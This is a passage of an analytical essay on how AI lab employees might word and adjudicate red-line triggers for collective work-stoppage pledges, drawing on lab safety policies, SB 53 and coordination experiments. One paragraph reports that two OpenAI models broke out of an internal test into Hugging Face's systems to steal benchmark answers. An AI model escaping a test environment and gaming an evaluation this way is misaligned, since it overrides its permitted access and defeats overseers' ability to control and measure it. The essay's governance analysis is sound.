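# Specifying and adjudicating red-line triggers in AI lab employee pledges

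## What a pledge trigger is, and the two ways it can fail

Employees of an AI lab can promise one another, before any crisis, that they will act together if the lab does something they consider unacceptable. They might stop work on new models, resign, or refuse all work except safety research. This is a conditional pledge, in which each signatory promises to take a stated action if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. A red line is conduct by the lab that the signatories have said in advance they will not accept. The trigger is their attempt to state the red line in words people can act on.

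"Lab" here means one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. "Capability work" means research and engineering that makes those models more powerful, as opposed to work on making them safe. The wording of the trigger matters because people who fully agree on what they would do once it is met can still disagree about whether it has been met.

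### Why employees might want one

The labs depend on a few researchers who are hard to replace. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and their "enormous leverage" over employers. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee who objected to Google's contracts with the US immigration agency ICE reasoned similarly that the chief executive might listen if a few hard-to-replace people were ready to quit.

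One person acting alone gains much less from this. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary researcher who joins a lab for its safety commitments, tells the new boss what would make them quit, and then watches the lab drop the commitments. Quitting will not reverse the decision, and a threat to quit next time convinces nobody. The post proposes that many employees sign the same agreement to resign if the lab crosses certain red lines, and show it to their employer. The wording should be identical because hundreds of slightly different promises would give management nothing definite to weigh.

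Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 shows what an employee gives up by resigning without a condition. He left after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested (become his to keep), according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He therefore gave up his job and stock over conduct that had not yet happened. A pledge would have let him stay and commit to giving them up only if the lab did cut corners. However, his announcement drew more than 115 million views, and several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. A conditional promise might have attracted far less notice.

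*Contra Scott on SURA* (vitalik.eth, 2026) defends "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that anyone at a frontier lab who believes it is recklessly building world-ending technology should leave immediately and explain why to the media and governments. This approach has an advantage over a pledge because there is no trigger to draft or dispute. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Geoffrey Irving, 2026) argues that getting a company to agree to a conditional pause is not strictly easier than getting it to pause, because the condition commits it to act on ambiguous evidence. Employees who sign a conditional pledge make the same commitment.

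Most staff pressure so far has taken the form of open letters and protests. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* argues that these have stopped working. It cites Google, which let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2019 after employees objected, but in 2024 fired 50 who had protested a contract with the Israeli government. The record is more mixed, however. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Letters can also tell employees where their counterparts stand. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that this was the stated purpose of a 2026 letter on military uses of AI, signed by staff at both companies. But letters usually don't say what their signatories will do if their demands are refused.

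### How things stand in December 2026

No public joint pledge by lab employees that ties a promised action to a red line appears to be in force, though signatories could be keeping one private. There is a letter with a very large number of signatories, a union campaign about a different issue, and several proposals.

The letter is "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the full text with 1,224 signatories, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories warn that AI development may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow frontier development deliberately. They ask nothing of their employers, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across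 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the statement does not call on any company to slow down now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the language.

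thezvi quotes a count of most of the early signatures on the letter, which put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are weak evidence of how many people would sign a pledge. thezvi credits the letter's reach partly to deliberate vagueness, since people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether the time to act has come. A pledge trigger can't be vague about timing, because its purpose is to determine whether the time to act has come.

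Concern inside the labs has since become more specific. Mills (2026) reported in the November Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think the companies should stop training new models. Mills had more than two dozen sources but does not say how many employees hold these views, so the article is good evidence that the worry exists at both labs but weak evidence of how widespread it is. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that required sacrifices, and pointed to delays it had already accepted in training a recent model.

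The most organised staff action concerns military contracts. On November 12, two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which resolves disputes between employers and unions, to trigger a ballot covering roughly 1,000 Google DeepMind staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The workers also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and their wider campaign includes "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products (Fortune, 2026). These demands concern present contracts, and nobody involved has published a condition on future conduct that would set off a stoppage.

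The proposals come closer, but none includes a finished trigger. The LessWrong post on mass resignation calls defining the red lines "the hard part" and doesn't define them. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, from May 2026, plans a walk-away whose only condition is the number of people who sign. In the discussion of *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a contributor suggests that lab employees publish "yellow lines" at which they would seriously consider changing course, and red lines at which they commit to doing so.

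### A naive clause and what it leaves open

The obvious starting point for a trigger is what the labs have already promised. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The lab tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or carrying out AI research without people. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which the policy requires safeguards or a halt. Safeguards include securing the model against theft, filtering out dangerous requests, and monitoring what the model does inside the company.

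An employee who wants to hold the lab to this might write:

> I will stop capability work if my lab trains a model past a dangerous capability threshold without the safeguards it promised.

Most people would understand the sentence, and many worried employees could probably sign it. It would be very hard to use.

A pledge that doesn't specify which threshold it means is ambiguous, because a framework has several, with different consequences. Nolan writes that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the tier it labels "critical" until it can build better controls. Anthropic's policy in early February 2026 required the company to write an "affirmative case" when a model passed the threshold it called "AI R&D-4". This document identifies the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. One signatory might therefore stop work because a company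 failed to write a required document, while another would wait until a company failed to pause development.

Measurement is also a problem. Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", as quoted in The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential*. If the people who run the tests have to rely on judgement, an engineer on another team has little basis for deciding whether a trigger has been met. Part of the trouble is that progress comes in many small steps. A comment at *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* points to the very large gap between a model that aces benchmarks and one dangerous enough to mark a useful line, with no obvious place in between to draw it.

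The verb "trains" raises a different problem. A lab usually learns what a model can do by testing it, so the model may be past the threshold before anyone knows. Writing "releases" instead would give signatories an event they could all see, but it would exempt models that the lab keeps for itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the benchmark they were taking. One was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so a trigger limited to releases would not have covered it. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

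The naive clause doesn't specify when a commitment must have been "promised", which matters if the lab later changes its commitments. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Currier, 2026) reproduces a CNN report that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier commitments with a nonbinding framework that the company says can and will change. *They're playing with our lives* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the company removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. An employee who signed the naive clause in January could reasonably hold Anthropic to the commitments in force that month, and Anthropic could just as reasonably answer that it no longer makes them.

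The clause also doesn't name anyone to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have put OpenAI past its "critical" threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote at the end of July. A signatory at OpenAI would have had to choose between the experts and the employer, or wait. Finally, the clause sets no deadline. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it after the break-in, but without a deadline, signatories can't tell whether it acted in time.

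### The five parts of a usable trigger

These gaps sort into four parts that a trigger needs, and a fifth comes from the word "stop", which has no end.

| Part | What it has to settle | What the naive clause supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What the lab does or fails to do, and under which version of its promises | A description with several readings |
| Evidence | What counts as proof that the event happened | Nothing |
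| Adjudicator | Whose finding settles whether the trigger has fired | Nothing, so each signatory decides alone |
| Timetable | When safeguards must be in place, and when the pledged action is due | Nothing |
| Ending condition | What sends the signatories back to work | Nothing |

The timetable may include a cure period, a set time in which the lab can fix a breach before anyone has to act. The ending condition is easy to forget because nobody needs it until the stoppage has begun. Without one, the lab does not know what it would gain by fixing the breach, and signatories who return to work one at a time cannot tell whether they are breaking the pledge.

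### False alarms and missed crossings

A trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires but the lab did not do what the pledge was meant to prevent. A missed crossing occurs when the lab did do it but the trigger does not fire. Both are judged by the pledge's purpose, so a trigger can fail even when it is applied exactly as written. Suppose a lab finishes a promised security review four days late, while the model is switched off. The naive clause arguably fires, even though nobody was in danger. Or suppose the lab deletes the promise on Monday and starts training on Tuesday. The clause does not fire if it is read against the current policy, even though this is what its signatories feared.

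After a false alarm, signatories can lose their jobs and unvested stock, and many foreign researchers can also lose the right to stay in the country. US law gives strikers limited protection, since employers can permanently replace people who strike over economic demands. Signatories will also find it harder to persuade anyone the next time. The lab loses weeks of research and perhaps some of its lead, despite having behaved acceptably. A missed crossing does signatories less immediate harm. They keep their jobs and go on building the system they had promised not to build, while outsiders may take their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. The lab can continue its work, but it also carries the risk that the pledge was meant to reduce, and its employees' signatures are no longer evidence of its caution.

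Both errors also weaken the pledge as a deterrent. Suppose a stoppage would cost the lab an amount *L*, and the trigger fires with probability *a* if the lab crosses the line and *b* if it does not. Crossing then adds (*a* − *b*) × *L* to the lab's expected costs, so the pledge does not deter a lab that expects a stoppage whatever it does. With *a* at 90% and *b* at 10%, crossing adds 80% of *L*. If missed crossings lower *a* to 60% and false alarms raise *b* to 30%, it adds only 30%.

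Drafters can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, and signatories will not all want the same balance. Let *F* be how bad it is for a signatory to act on a false alarm, and *M* how bad it is to keep working through a real crossing, each compared with having chosen correctly. If the signatory puts the probability of a real crossing at *p*, acting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm should act at anything above 20%. A colleague on a work visa, for whom a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed crossing, should act only above 75%, so the two could interpret the evidence the same way and still choose differently.

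How much this matters depends on how the drafters word the event. A hard line fires when a described event happens, with no further judgement, while a soft line fires when the signatory judges that a general description fits. Legal writers similarly distinguish a rule, which fixes in advance what counts as crossing the line, from a standard, which leaves people to judge that afterwards. "My lab releases a model that scores above 80% on this test" is a hard line, and a lab can avoid crossing it by keeping the model in-house or by releasing one that scores 79%. "My lab acts recklessly" is a soft line that covers both of these workarounds, but it leaves the visa holder and the colleague to decide separately, one at 75% and the other at 20%.

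## The first view: tie the trigger to the lab's own safety policy

There are three main views on how to word a trigger. The first is that signatories should borrow the wording from the lab's own safety framework and act when the lab breaks that framework. The visa holder and the colleague would then not have to agree on what counts as reckless, because their employer has already published what it considers too dangerous.

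This approach is attractive mainly because the lab wrote the policy itself. Management can't dismiss a promise its own board approved as naive or badly informed as easily as it could dismiss a line drafted by employees. Signatories who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that the company should do what it publicly promised.

Staff also know these documents and have some means of checking whether the lab follows them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to assessing the dangers its models pose in a Risk Report published every three to six months. All regular-clearance staff receive a version with few redactions. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures.

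On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several breaches that it found when it reviewed its first year under its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it had not used basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The company's openness about them is encouraging for this view, but a pledge triggered by any breach would have stopped work over a three-day delay.

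Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. Employees who stopped work because a lab breached its framework could argue that the lab had also broken the law.

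However, the document that legally binds a lab may not be the one its employees know. Where California's SB 53 defines terms differently from Anthropic's policy, the company meets the legal requirements through "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A pledge that relies on SB 53 should therefore also name the compliance document. The act allows a lab to rewrite its framework, but the lab must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

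### What the labs have committed to

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four capability thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers models that could automate research, though Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research.

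Anthropic would cross the fourth threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold gain, and a doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Few employees could work out for themselves whether progress had reached that rate.

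Crossing a threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. For each threshold, the policy gives the company's own plan and a stricter recommendation for the whole industry. The plan for automated research includes keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work, testing models for dangerous tendencies, and having an outside expert review the Risk Report. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

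The promises to delay, which are in an appendix, cover two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and it must delay until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

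The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trust is made up of outside trustees who can appoint most of the board. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so employees may get no warning.

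OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the "high" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI's pledge to pause applies at this level. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a stronger requirement than before. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't set a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

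OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough, with advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 revision dropped an earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk". The revision also let OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment, and signatories could treat that announcement as a trigger without judging the model themselves.

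Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives signatories less to tie a trigger to. In the first version, from 2024, the company promised to "formulate a response plan" when a model reached an early-warning threshold, but didn't specify what the plan would contain. The third version, from September 2025, requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a "critical capability level". A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For models that could speed up AI research, the requirement also covers large-scale internal use. The company itself judges whether the argument is adequate, and it can revise the framework.

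| Commitment | Could it serve as a trigger? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" when the case rests on competitors' risks | Yes. The approval exists or it doesn't, though executives decide whether the case rests on competitors |
| Anthropic: "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Only while the company believes it has a significant lead, or that all its close competitors are careful |
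| Anthropic: outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report on a model past the automated-research threshold | Yes, once the company accepts that the model is past the threshold and the redactions are heavy |
| Anthropic: "we will protect reporters from retaliation" | Yes, but the two sides may dispute why someone lost a job |
| OpenAI: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks | Not without someone to judge what is sufficient |
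| OpenAI: a halt at the "critical" level | Yes, if OpenAI declares that a model has reached it |
| OpenAI: public acknowledgement that it is lowering its requirements because of a rival | Yes, though OpenAI could lower them without acknowledging it |
| Google DeepMind: an adequate safety case before launch | Only if the company launches with no safety case at all |

The commitments that work best as triggers are mostly procedural, because an employee can more easily find out whether the board approved a report than whether the report was right. A trigger based on procedural commitments would be met if a lab skipped its own checks, but not if it carried out every check and then made a reckless decision.

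A lab's most important precautions may also be missing from its framework. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company's next model would be six weeks late and more than 100 staff would move to safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the new measures as voluntary steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it could reverse them without breaching its policy, and doing so would not trigger a pledge based on that policy.

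### What version 3 removed

Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic's policy contained the kind of promise that would be most useful for a pledge. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public promise that Anthropic will neither train nor deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safety and security measures keep the risk acceptable. The original 2023 version stated what Anthropic would do if its ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

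Version 3 replaced this with the company plans, industry recommendations and limited delay promises described above. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, argued that making such specific commitments had been a mistake. The old promise had never been absolute, since Version 2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and lobbied the US government for regulation.

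GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research organisation, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other labs will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An employee could agree with both points and still not know whether the rewrite had triggered a pledge to act on a "violation".

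### One employee's conditions for quitting

This question has come up in practice at least once. Before the rewrite, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, published a sample of the conditions under which he would resign. He had written each one down either before he joined or when the subject came up later. He called some hard lines and others soft ones. He also committed to not counting his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay.

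He gave four examples:

- he thought Anthropic was on net bad for the world;
- the company abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust and put nothing good in its place;
- "Severe or willful violation of our RSP, or misleading the public about it";
- he lost trust in the integrity of the leadership.

The condition about the trust is the closest to a hard line, although people could disagree about what counts as "good". The third condition ties his resignation to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as the first view recommends. He set these conditions only for his own resignation, but a joint pledge could easily have used the same words.

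Before the rewrite was an issue, one reader asked whether "severe or willful" applied only to violations or also to misleading the public. The same reader thought that Anthropic had left a convenient misconception about the policy uncorrected, somewhat willfully but perhaps not severely. That might or might not be grounds for resigning, depending on how one reads the sentence.

After version 3 of the policy came out, a critic asked why it did not count as a wilful violation. The critic could not see what would count if abandoning the policy's central promise did not, unless Hatfield-Dodds decided that Anthropic was bad for the world or that its leaders were untrustworthy. Hatfield-Dodds already had separate conditions for both of those, so the condition about violating the policy seemed to add nothing.

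Hatfield-Dodds replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He gave five examples of serious or wilful violations:

1. going ahead on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, without approval from the board and the trust;
2. breaking the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead;
3. knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report;
4. redacting too much from the reports given to external reviewers;
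5. retaliating against someone who reports a breach.

He also denied that Anthropic had changed the policy because it was too costly. He thought that following version 2 would not have led to good outcomes and that version 3 was a better response to the situation. He added that a bad update might trigger his conditions about the company's effect on the world or its leaders' integrity, but that this one did not.

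Another critic addressed the second half of the condition, guessing that most people had taken the policy to mean "we won't do this" rather than "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". If so, Anthropic had either broken an implied promise not to abandon the commitment or misled the public by letting people believe it had made one. To answer this, Hatfield-Dodds would have to show that the public had understood that the commitment could be revised, or deny that there was an implied promise.

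### Was the condition met?

Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument about what "violation of our RSP" means. The policy had always contained a procedure for changing it, and using that procedure is not a breach. Anthropic had already amended the policy several times, and it announced the new version openly, which critics of the rewrite acknowledged was better than quietly ignoring the old one. If every weakening counted as a violation, Anthropic would have violated its policy in October 2024, when it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. It made that change because the shorter interval had pushed teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

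His five examples also answer the complaint that the condition adds nothing. An employee could believe that Anthropic was good for the world and still resign because it had punished a colleague for reporting a breach. But at least the first two examples depend on clauses in version 3, which shows that by "our RSP" he means whichever version is in force. On that reading, a lab that foresees a breach can avoid it by changing the policy first. For such breaches, the probability that a real crossing triggers the pledge (*a* in the earlier formula) falls towards zero, even though these are the deliberate decisions that a pledge has the best chance of deterring.

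The critics have a stronger case that Anthropic misled the public. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier online argument, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later explained that he had meant the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. That is a fair reading of his words, but someone deciding whether to join Anthropic could easily have heard a stronger promise.

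There is also evidence against the charge. The published text allowed Anthropic to amend the policy, and in 2024 a critic on LessWrong pointed out that the policy required a pause only until Anthropic changed it. A careful reader could not have been deceived about that. So whether the public was misled depends on whether "the public" means careful readers or people who relied on what employees told them, and the condition does not define the term.

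An implied promise never to rewrite the policy would also be hard to defend. Habryka himself called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. His position suggests a narrower promise, that the lab may change its commitments but should expect consequences if it does. A pledge could impose those consequences if its drafters write them into the text.

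The ambiguity did Hatfield-Dodds little harm because he was the only person bound by his list, he knew what he had meant, and he had two broader conditions to fall back on. If several hundred people had signed the same sentence, they would probably have disagreed in February 2026 about whether it required them to stop work.

### Freezing the text

The simplest fix is for the pledge to refer to "version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026" instead of "our RSP", with a copy attached, so that later edits to the policy would not affect the pledge. All signatories need the same version, whatever date they sign. A digital fingerprint of the file can prove that nobody has altered the copy. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, already records fingerprints and timestamps for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page.

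The rewrite alone would not have triggered a pledge that froze the policy's text. Suppose employees had signed in January 2026 and frozen version 2.2, which promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The pledge would still have held Anthropic to that promise after the company deleted it on February 24, but Anthropic would have broken the promise only by later training or deploying such a model without those safeguards. By Anthropic's own assessment, Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the AI research threshold.

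A frozen version also preserves its mistakes. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its definition of automated AI research, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. Signatories who had frozen the May version could reasonably have counted the threshold as crossed in that case. They would then be stopping work over a definition the lab had since tried to correct, possibly for good reasons.

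Some of the text also depends on documents that keep changing. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its present protections but warns that "specifics may change". The targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals, would make good triggers because they have dates, but the policy describes them as "not hard commitments", and Anthropic can change them. One target was an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed it in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. Drafters who want to rely on a target like this would have to copy it into the pledge.

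The date of freezing matters even more. Employees who freeze the current Anthropic policy in December 2026 get a text that no longer contains the general promise to pause. They could freeze version 2.2 instead, but they would then lose the main advantage of this view, because Anthropic could answer that it withdrew that promise publicly and explained why. They could also wait. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company is preparing a further policy on the speed of development, which might contain something better to freeze.

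### Listing clauses and guarding them against amendment

Drafters can keep late paperwork from triggering a work stoppage by listing the clauses whose breach counts. For Anthropic, the list might include approval by the board and the trust, external review, protection from retaliation and the promises to delay. It should also include the definitions those clauses depend on, because redefining "highly capable" would weaken a promise about highly capable models without changing its wording. The procedure for amendments should be listed too. The drawback is that the pledge doesn't cover breaches of clauses that nobody thought to include.

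The remaining gap is the one that opened in February. To close it, the pledge can treat the removal or weakening of a listed clause as a trigger in its own right:

> I will stop capability work if Anthropic breaks, removes or weakens any clause listed below, as worded in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Removal is easy to see, but "weakens" needs a test. A natural test is whether the new text permits anything the old text forbade. The table applies this test to every amendment in Anthropic's changelog, as if a pledge had listed the whole policy.

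| Version | Change | Does it permit something previously forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Lengthened the testing interval from three months to six | Yes |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added thresholds, but dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Yes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that security must guard against | Yes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the general commitment to pause | Yes |
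| 3.1, April 2026 | Reworded the automated-research threshold | Arguable |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the trust power to request external reviews | No |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Arguable |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required Anthropic to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Yes |

Over 21 months, at least five of the eight amendments would have triggered the pledge. Most signatories would regard several of these as false alarms. If the pledge had listed only the commitment to pause, it would have been triggered once, in February 2026. But the lab could then have weakened that commitment without triggering the pledge, by changing what counted as a threshold or an adequate safeguard. Adding the security requirements to the list would have closed part of that gap, and the pledge would also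 have been triggered in May 2025.

Comparing whole documents by computer makes the problem worse. In August, ConductAtlas detected that one featured article had replaced another on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page. The service rated the change as low severity, but it would have triggered a pledge tied to "any change".

Drafters could exempt amendments that replace a clause with something at least as protective. This would let the lab correct mistakes, but the trigger would then depend partly on someone's judgment of whether the replacement was as protective. Anthropic might well have argued that version 3 qualified, because it added Risk Reports and external review.

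An amendment trigger may also discourage honesty. If openly changing a clause sets off a stoppage, managers have a reason to leave the clause in place and interpret it more loosely. Anthropic's policy assigns the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and a new interpretation need not appear in any changelog. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints, which is a reason to avoid a trigger that penalizes a lab whenever it admits that a promise was mistaken.

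Better drafting also can't make up for promises that a lab never made. Employees at Google DeepMind would have far fewer clauses to list than employees at Anthropic, even though Google DeepMind's models may be just as dangerous. And if labs learn that their staff will strike over published commitments, their easiest response is to publish fewer.

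## The second view: write fixed lines the lab does not control

A lab can rewrite its safety policy or publish a thinner one, so the second view leaves the policy out of the trigger altogether. The signatories pick a number or an event that someone outside the lab has defined:

> I will stop capability work if my lab trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

California uses the same figure in SB 53 to decide which models count as "frontier" models. Management can choose whether to cross this line but can't redefine it. People who favor such lines accept that the number will sometimes be too high or too low, because a fixed number should let everyone who signed tell at the same moment that it is time to act.

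### Why a conspicuous line helps

Stopping work alone achieves little, so each signatory's decision depends on what they expect the others to do. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City with no prior arrangement and no way to communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People chose noon because they expected others to choose it and to expect the same of them, though 11:40 would have worked just as well. An answer that stands out in this way is called a focal point.

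Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Two enemies can both keep to "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. Signatories have an easier task because they can talk while they draft the pledge. But they may not be able to talk freely once a crisis starts, so they need a line they can apply without further discussion.

The visa holder would act only above a 75% chance of a real crossing, and the colleague would act above 20%. If the evidence builds over several months under a soft line, the colleague stops work early and alone, and may have lost their job by the time the visa holder is convinced. Under a hard line, both stop on the same day.

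Acting together also makes a false alarm less harmful to each signatory. If hundreds of people stop at once and the lab can't easily replace them, the harm to each might be halved. By the earlier formula, the visa holder would then act above 60% (1.5 / 2.5) instead of 75%. Nobody has measured how much acting together reduces this harm at an AI lab, but any reduction makes reluctant signatories more willing to act.

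### What the threshold experiments found

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people behave when they must reach a target together and don't know where it is. They put players in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid each member 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

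Groups that knew the target usually reached it, even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. When the target itself was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

The reason lies in the payoffs. An equal share of 150 chips is 15 each, which costs a player €6. If the group is heading for exactly 150, a player who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the target is uncertain and the group has passed 100 chips, one more €1 chip cuts the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets 5 cents back. The ten players together gain €2 from the €1 chip, but no individual has a selfish reason to buy it.

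In a 2014 follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed if the range of possible targets was narrower than a certain width and fail if it was wider. With the payoffs above, that width is about 16 chips, beyond which an extra chip is no longer worthwhile for its buyer. The results strongly supported the prediction, and behavior changed sharply near the dividing line.

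The players could also announce what they intended to give. Groups that knew the target mostly gave what they had pledged. When the target was uncertain, groups pledged less than their members had proposed for the group, and then gave less than they had pledged. This finding is the closest to the situation of lab employees, whose pledges are worthless if most of them back out.

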